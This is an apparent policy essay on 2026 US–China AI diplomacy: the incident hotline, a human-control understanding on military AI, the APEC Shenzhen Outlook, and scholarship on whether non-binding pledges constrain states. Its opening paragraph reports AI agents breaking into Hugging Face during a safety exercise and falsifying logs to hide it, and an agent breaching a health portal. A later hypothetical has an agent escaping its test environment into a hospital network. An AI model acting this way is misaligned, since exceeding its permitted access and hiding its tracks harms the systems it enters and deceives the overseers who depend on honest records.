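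VOA reports that over the summer, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

Trump received Xi at the White House in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the two results that the White House announced. The first was a Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI", due to meet by November. The second was a communication channel for incidents, which some compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Bessent had focused on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before.

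Beijing described the same agreement differently. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The phrase is close to the title of China's 2024 plan for capacity building. Guo also wanted the UN to have a central role in governing AI, which the United States had resisted for the previous year. He stressed respect, fairness and reciprocity between the two countries, so Beijing may have valued the talks partly because China took part as an equal.

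Bessent's list of topics was narrower. It included uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The agreement did not change Trump's mind about speed. He said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

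### How an incident channel might work

Suppose an AI agent escapes an American company's test environment and gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American servers and have to guess whether it is an accident or an attack. Washington could quickly tell them which accounts to block, which might stop them from retaliating.

The two governments have not said publicly which incidents would justify such a message. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that they would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country could be enough. This lower threshold would produce more false alarms but would be more likely to bring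 a warning before the damage was done.

Triolo also noted that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Without those reports, a government might learn of an accident too late to give its rival much notice. The channel would also need technical staff. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert.

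The AI channel of September 2026 resembled the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow more than the agreement the two powers added in 1971. The hotline, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, gave them a way to communicate but did not oblige them to use it. Under the 1971 agreement, they had to notify each other immediately of certain accidental or unauthorised incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation.

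A government also has reason to keep quiet about an accident, because explaining it may mean revealing what its most advanced models can do and how their developers lost control of them. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected such information. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, doubted that the two sides could go much further. He argued that China was close enough to the United States to believe it could catch up, and that the September results might already be near the most that the relationship could bear.

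### Human control, as each side described it

Expectations for the November summit in Shenzhen were somewhat higher. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This would have gone further than a hotline, because each side would have learned something about how the other decides that a model is safe. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

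Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

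The Chinese account is less specific than Bessent's. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control". That sentence does not mention the armed forces, and it records a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement. The two accounts are compatible, because an AI under human control would presumably not start a battle. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, both governments published the commitment.

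Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include a drone's choice of a single target, but "major military actions" might not. "Involved" is even vaguer, since it could describe a soldier who approves each shot, one who watches a screen with a button that stops the firing, or one who gave the order to a whole swarm of drones an hour before. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

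Compliance with it would be harder to verify than compliance with the Antarctic Treaty. An observer can see a fortification, but a drone that waits for a human's approval may look the same as one that doesn't. The difference can be a software setting, which a commander could change on the first day of a war.

The agreement is therefore weak as a restraint. A Pentagon directive had required appropriate human judgement over the use of force since 2012, so the United States did not clearly give up anything it had planned. On 30 September, seven weeks before the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (now titled Secretary of War) had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Nothing Bessent described would prevent the command from growing. An order from Hegseth withdrawing or redesigning a weapon because of what Trump had told Xi would be stronger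 evidence of restraint.

CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could limit military AI together with China and still win the race. He answered that these were separate matters. He said of the race, "We must stay ahead", and called Chinese models dangerous, but he said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He has a point, since two rivals can both want to avoid an accidental war. But the two matters are separate only as long as both sides keep their word, because a military that takes a minute to approve each strike may lose to one that takes a second.

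Trump was vaguer about the results, which he announced as "joint guardrails". He said he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He was also blunter about the race, telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue in November. Two days before the summit, the talks were still due, and afterwards Bessent and Trump described an understanding between the two presidents. There is no public sign yet of the exchange on testing that Bessent had expected. A fourth Trump–Xi meeting was due in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

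### The Shenzhen Outlook

China had a second opportunity in Shenzhen, as host of that year's APEC summit. The forum's 21 members include the United States and Taiwan and adopt texts by consensus. According to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, China proposed a statement on 16 November on the digital economy and AI for human well-being, which would address the dangers of unsafe development. The next day, Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory meetings, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI (AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)).

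Taiwan's delegation said, however, that members were still arguing over terms in the draft, including "AI" and "SI", though it cautioned against seeing this simply as a fight between Washington and Beijing. *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, also relays a Reuters report that the host had chosen to call the result an "Outlook" instead of the usual "Declaration".

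The leaders adopted the Shenzhen Outlook on 19 November. In the Chinese version, 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), AI appears by name only in a warning about malicious use, in the title of an APEC initiative for 2026–2030 and in a list of the year's ministerial meetings. Elsewhere the leaders refer to "digital and emerging technologies". In the English version, even the warning omits the term and refers to the "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies", as quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*. That wording may have spared the drafters from choosing between the Chinese term and the American one.

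The leaders also adopted a separate statement, which Xinhua published as *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). If this was what remained of China's proposal, the title no longer mentioned AI or human well-being.

The Chinese text of the Outlook still uses universal language, with the leaders supporting a responsible approach to new technologies that will benefit all people. They agreed on who should gain from the technology, but on its governance they did little more than praise APEC's efforts to advance the discussion. *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, notes that observers had expected China to press for regulation.

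Chinese media presented the outcome as a larger success. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026) called the text a four-year roadmap for areas including AI governance, although it contains no rules for AI. Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) still called it a declaration and presented it as a sign of consensus among all 21 members.

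Trump's speech helps explain the summit's limited result. According to Interfax-Ukraine, citing Fox News, he said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and anything else that might control or restrain it. He justified this partly by AI's benefit to humanity, claiming that Americans had invented super intelligence, that it offered extraordinary opportunities to people all over the world, and that governments should therefore do nothing that might destroy its potential. He accepted that there were "some bad elements" and that leaders had to be careful with them.

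### Fear of accidents or benefit for all

The content of the bilateral agreements suggests that fear motivated them. The channel is for incidents, and Bessent's topics were runaway agents and weapons in the hands of terrorists. Each government would want to hear about such dangers even if it cared only about its own citizens. The channel would have been just as useful to both governments without any reference to benefits.

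The arrangement also has few beneficiaries. The announcements do not require Washington or Beijing to warn third countries. Australia, Kenya and Brazil are not parties to the channel, although Australia said that an American company's agent had breached one of its health portals. An arrangement designed for all humanity would probably have at least shared the warnings with them.

The timing supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. The governments agreed on the channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and experts used that attack to explain the channel's purpose. But American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, and in May, before the summer's incidents, Bessent was already speaking of talks. The accidents therefore did not start the conversation, though they probably made the subject more urgent and the agenda more concrete.

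Either government could have wanted the AI hotline for reasons other than universal benefit or fear of rogue agents. Bessent, who led for the Americans, was also handling tariffs, farm purchases and investment, and both presidents wanted their trade truce to last. A hotline was easy to add to a package of that kind, and it let Trump claim an achievement and Xi appear as the equal partner of the United States.

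The best argument that the universal language mattered is that it made the agreement easier to defend. Guo could present a deal with a rival as a service to the world, and Chinese diplomats had been using the phrase for two years. Earlier declarations may also have given officials some practice in discussing AI risks. Both effects are plausible, but they have more to do with how the governments explained the channel than why they wanted it. American officials managed with hardly any of this language.

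Through the channel, Washington and Beijing may eventually give each other better evidence than any declaration could that they take the danger seriously. A government that reports its own accident when it could have stayed silent does so even though the report embarrasses one of its leading companies and gives a competitor useful information.

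## Whether declarations change what states do

A government gives up far less by endorsing a declaration than by admitting an accident to a rival, so an endorsement is weaker evidence of what the government intends. Economists and political scientists have long studied whether statements that require no sacrifice and promises that no one enforces change anyone's conduct. Little of their work concerns AI, but it helps distinguish the possible explanations of the record since 2023.

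### When free talk is believable

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) examined messages that can be sent without expense, bind nobody and cannot be checked by the listener. They found that such messages can be informative if the speaker does not gain from misleading the listener. Suppose Sally, a job applicant, would be miserable in a post that didn't suit her abilities. She then has no reason to lie about them, and her employer can take her word. But if a harder post pays more and her work is difficult to monitor, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim.

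They use two tests for promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The table gives one player's payoffs in two of their games.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only this player cooperates | Only the other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
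| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 1 more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so a promise to cooperate fails both tests. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch rabbits alone. A hunter whose partner believes her promise to hunt stag does best to keep it, earning 9 instead of 8. But if she plans to catch rabbits, she still wants her partner to hunt stag, because she then has the rabbits to herself and earns 8 instead of 7. Because she would make the promise either way, the game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that it was not credible. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talking would still help the hunters a good deal.

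With these payoffs, a hunter may also need a lot of reassurance before she hunts stag. If she thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability q, her expected payoff is 9q from hunting stag and 8q + 7(1 − q), or 7 + q, from hunting rabbits. Hunting stag is worth the risk only if q is at least 7/8, or 87.5 percent. If a declaration raised her confidence from 50 to 80 percent, she would still hunt rabbits.

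Roussel and colleagues' Trust case resembles the stag hunt, since each state would pause if it were sure the other would too. When both states fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and better wording in declarations cannot help them.

Farrell and Rabin also describe a case in which Sally is tempted to exaggerate her ability only a little. The employer can't trust a precise claim from her but can trust a rough one, because overstating her ability by a whole category would get her a job she couldn't do. The further their interests diverge, the vaguer her claims have to be for the employer to believe them. This is a charitable explanation of why rivals sign such general sentences about AI. Drafters also choose general sentences because they are easy to comply with.

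*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a message more believable. They can sink costs by spending money they can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by committing themselves in front of a domestic audience that will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely if someone challenges them.

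The travel and drafting behind AI declarations cost almost nothing, and ignoring the declarations carries little political risk. Few American voters could say what was in the Bletchley Declaration, so a president who ignores it has little to fear from them. Reiter (2025) recalls in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that after 1945 the United States had to make its commitments to defend distant interests believable, and that the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states tie their hands. A comparable step for AI might be a law giving foreign hospitals an enforceable claim to American computing power, but no government has offered anything like it.

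### Treaties that ask for little

Some scholars of international law have found that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted this but argued that states may comply because their treaties require little of them. They gave the example of a school board member who hears few wrong notes from orchestras that have cut their rehearsals by three-quarters, and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, when the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

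A treaty's depth of cooperation is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model of a trade deal, deeper cooperation requires a harsher threat against cheating. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and punish cheating by abandoning the deal for a while. A threat to abandon it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut. The deepest cut that threats of this kind can sustain is about 37 percent, and it holds only if each country threatens never to cooperate again.

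Downs and colleagues found that many American arms agreements since 1945 required little of the countries that signed them. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. The second, in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. In trade, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as the rules became more demanding. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, but the World Trade Organization's rules of the 1990s authorised retaliation unless every member objected.

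Two late Cold War treaties count against this argument. One abolished a whole class of missiles and the other cut accountable warheads by about 40 percent, both with little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system changed so much that the old rivalry is the wrong baseline. This reply is more convincing for the second treaty than for the first, which the two powers signed in 1987, when the Soviet Union was still intact. Deep restraint without punishment appears to be possible but rare.

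They warn against judging a declaration by how many of its promises governments keep. A government could honour every sentence of the New Delhi declaration without changing its budget, so full compliance would show very little about whether the declaration had any effect.

### What followed human rights treaties

Human rights treaties resemble AI pledges more than trade deals do, because governments can sign them for show and other states seldom punish a breach. For *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) assembled nearly forty years of data on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries.

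Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after Hathaway controlled for influences such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was quite often associated with a worse record than expected, and no treaty was reliably associated with a better one. Full democracies did somewhat better. For example, those that ratified the treaty on women's political rights had more women in parliament than expected. But even among full democracies, ratifying the torture convention was associated with more reported torture.

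Hathaway suggests that a treaty is supposed to change what a government does, but also lets the government announce where it stands. If outsiders reward the announcement and rarely check the conduct, ratifying can relieve the pressure for expensive reforms. She is careful about the causal claim because governments with worse records may be more inclined to ratify, and she had found no satisfactory statistical way to correct for that.

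Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored each government from 1 to 5 for murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. They compared these scores with how many of the six core UN human rights treaties each state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to.

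Repression tended to be worse where a government had joined more treaties and milder where its citizens belonged to more organisations. By the study's rounded estimates, citizens would have to belong to about 230 more organisations to offset the deterioration associated with one more treaty. That is a large increase, since the average country's citizens belonged to about 495. The treaty result was weaker when the analysis accounted for changes that affected all countries in the same year. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the pattern a "paradox of empty promises", because activists can still use a promise against a government that made it for show.

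Simmons (2009) is more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*. She argues that scholars had looked for enforcement between states when they should have looked inside them. A ratified treaty can change a leader's priorities, give judges a rule to apply, and encourage people to organise by making them think they might win. She combined statistics with case studies and found that ratification improved states' practice on average, especially in the many countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies.

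One of Simmons's examples is Chile, where Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the UN convention against torture without foreseeing that later governments would use it to hold him to account. She adds that explicit promises make some excuses less plausible. For example, a government that has agreed to educate girls cannot as easily blame a shortage of money for educating only boys.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because an average over all countries can hide an improvement in those where people have both a reason to protest and some chance of success. Simmons's result is still discouraging for AI, because neither China, a stable autocracy, nor the United States, a long-established democracy, belongs to the group in which treaties helped most.

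### When governments' own words trap them

A promise can also constrain a government because other governments quote it. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union decided to expand into Central and Eastern Europe when most members had reasons to resist. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that German influence would grow. When the Union had twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment.

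The applicants could not force the Union to admit them. Trade with the Union made up 40 to 65 percent of total trade for most of them, while trade with them made up no more than about 5 percent of its members' external trade on average. But for decades the Union had justified itself as a community of all Europe's liberal democracies, and the applicants and their supporters contrasted this claim with how it was treating them. The reluctant members could not openly refuse without damaging their own standing, so they gave way. In March 1998 the Union began the accession process with ten countries, eight of which joined in 2004.

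This is the best evidence here that words can lead governments to act against their material interests. But it depended on a community whose members agreed on what the words meant and cared about one another's opinion. The United States and China do not belong to such a community. China tried something similar in July 2024, when its UN ambassador used the two resolutions' language on inclusive business to argue against a proposed American investment rule. The Treasury issued the final rule that October.

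A government can also avoid the trap by not signing, which may help explain the American refusal in Paris.

### How far these results carry over

AI declarations differ from human rights treaties in ways that mostly make them weaker. No judge can enforce them, and they rarely describe forbidden conduct. The Convention against Torture prohibits an act that a victim can report, whereas it's unclear who could complain that an AI had failed to be "for the good of all", or to whom. No committee examines how each government carries out the Bletchley Declaration. Signing a declaration also takes less effort than ratifying a treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, so a signature is weaker evidence of a government's intentions.

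Hathaway notes that a government that abuses its own citizens does not directly harm other states, so they have little incentive to police human rights treaties. Rivals in AI, by contrast, do threaten each other. If a declaration contained a precise limit, the United States and China would both watch closely for breaches, and each could retaliate against a breach by abandoning the limit too.

The declarations are also new. The Bletchley Declaration is three years old, whereas the human rights studies cover decades. The most encouraging precedent for a non-binding text, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, took longer than three years to have an effect. In it, the Soviet Union and its allies joined Western governments in promising to respect human rights, a promise the communist governments probably expected to ignore. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui cite research by Daniel Thomas, who found that activists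 used the pledge to press for political change in the socialist states. Communist rule in Eastern Europe began to collapse fourteen years after Helsinki. At that pace, the Bletchley Declaration's effects would appear in 2037, and AI could change a great deal before then.

### What became of the AI commitments

Some of the promises made since 2023 are specific enough to check.

| Commitment | What followed |
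|---|---|
| Bletchley: meet again in 2024 | The Seoul summit |
| Bletchley: a scientific report on the risks | Yoshua Bengio's panel published its first full report in January 2025 |
| Bletchley: a network of safety research | Institutes met in November 2024, without China |
| Seoul ministers: work out thresholds for severe risks | The Paris and New Delhi texts contain none |
| Global Digital Compact: a scientific panel and a dialogue | The General Assembly created both in 2025, and the United States later voted against the list of panel members |
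| China's 2024 plan: ten workshops by the end of 2025 | China held workshops and later promised 5,000 training places |
| American partnership of 2024: $100 million for developing countries | No full public account of what the companies delivered |

Governments did better at keeping their promises to meet, study and train than their promise to agree on thresholds, which could have given officials grounds to tell a company to stop. Later summit texts dropped the thresholds. This is a small set of promises, but it fits the expectation that states comply most readily when compliance requires little change.

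The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Most did so around that time, but several missed the deadline. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published the model's safety information. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

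*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about eight similar promises made in 2023. The average score was only a little over half, and the companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. That low score may be unfair, because it is based on public information and a careful company might keep its security arrangements secret.

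None of this is evidence about the rivalry between states, because a company can publish an excellent safety framework while its government does everything it can to keep the company ahead of China.

### Pledges that pass for action

AI pledges could do harm by relieving pressure in the way Hathaway describes. Suppose legislators ask a minister for a law requiring independent tests of powerful models. If the minister can answer that the companies have already made international commitments, some legislators may be satisfied and the bill may die. The public would then have less protection than if nobody had signed the pledges.

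The Bletchley Declaration could have made it easier for Britain to put off binding rules on AI. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak said his government would not rush to regulate, while the Labour opposition wanted binding rules. But he gave other reasons for waiting, including the need to understand the technology first, and he might well have waited without a summit. The European Union endorsed the Declaration and five weeks later reached political agreement on its binding AI Act, so the Declaration did not stop governments determined to legislate.

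The human rights evidence for this kind of harm is also uncertain. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui could not tell whether ratification encouraged repression or whether governments that were already becoming more repressive happened to ratify. Showing that an AI pledge did harm is as hard as showing that one caused restraint. It would require finding a measure that officials were ready to take and dropped because of the pledge.

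### Four explanations of the AI record

Whether the pledges failed to slow an AI race depends partly on how much of a race there was. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 against describing AI as a race, found little evidence that China's government was racing the United States to build superintelligence. He argued that Americans who said otherwise risked starting such a race. If he is right, there was probably no Chinese project of that kind for the pledges to slow.

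His argument leaves the contests over chips and military AI standing, so the pledges still had something to restrain.

The table sets out four explanations of what the universal language has been doing and what each would lead an observer to expect.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The words are empty | Governments act as they would have done anyway and don't much care what the texts say |
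| They restrain slowly by giving critics a standard | Little changes at first, then governments make concessions after critics cite the pledges |
| They keep channels open | Officials who meet over declarations go on to make narrower and more useful agreements |
| They are weapons in a contest for followers | Governments write for third countries and avoid texts that would help a rival |

The history of American chip export controls is the strongest evidence that the declarations don't change what states do, since universal benefit was not a main official reason for any decision to tighten or loosen the controls. The declarations also gained support as they came to contain fewer demands, most clearly between Paris and New Delhi.

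But governments do care about the wording of these texts. The United States did not sign in Paris, China did not sign in Seoul, and diplomats at APEC argued over "AI" and "SI". If the texts had no consequences, signing them would have been simplest. These disputes may have been over symbols, since officials often fight over symbols that never affect a budget, but even then the symbols matter to the officials.

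Helsinki and Simmons's research support the idea that pledges gradually restrain those who make them, and the dispute over Gemini is a small example from AI. Parliamentarians had a written promise and a date, so they could accuse Google of breaking a specific commitment, and the company felt obliged to answer. Without the Seoul commitments, they could only have said that Google ought to be more careful.

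This explanation works less well for governments. States' pledges about AI seldom contain a date or a measurable duty. Chinese activists cannot safely campaign against their government's military AI by quoting its speeches about humanity. American activists can, but Trump withdrew much of the language they might have quoted when he revoked Biden's order. The explanation is also hard to refute unless its supporters name an early sign of success, because otherwise they can always ask for more time.

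Declarations may help open channels between governments. Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI two weeks after both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the Geneva talks, the Lima understanding and the incident channel followed. Farrell and Rabin's theory suggests why such talks could work. Neither government gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack, so both have a reason to be truthful about accidents, and even non-binding talk can be useful. Officials who have already argued over words such as "risk" and "control" may also need less time to understand each other in an emergency.

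The channel between the United States and China seems to have survived without the declarations. The United States rejected the Paris statement and opposed the UN's scientific panel, but still went on to reach its most practical agreement with China. Trade talks and meetings between the presidents had kept the two sides in contact. China was also outside the network of safety institutes, where officials would have gained the most experience of working together. Declarations may have helped the early contacts, but events after 2024 suggest they contributed little.

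The contest for followers explains more of the detail. It fits China's choice to support universal language at the UN but not in Seoul, and both governments' habit of attaching such language to products and training they wanted others to adopt. This behaviour resembles another of Farrell and Rabin's games, in which a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. Each announces a plan in the hope that the other will give in. Similarly, Washington and Beijing may both want common rules for AI, but each wants those rules to be its own.

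Against this, the United States has competed surprisingly poorly for followers. If followers had been its main aim, it would have signed the Paris declaration and accepted the UN's panel of forty scientists, since neither step would have required much of it. Most developing countries also declined to choose between the two resolutions. And Beijing passed up an obvious chance to win them over when it responded to the chip rule of November 2026 without accusing Washington of betraying its promises to humanity.
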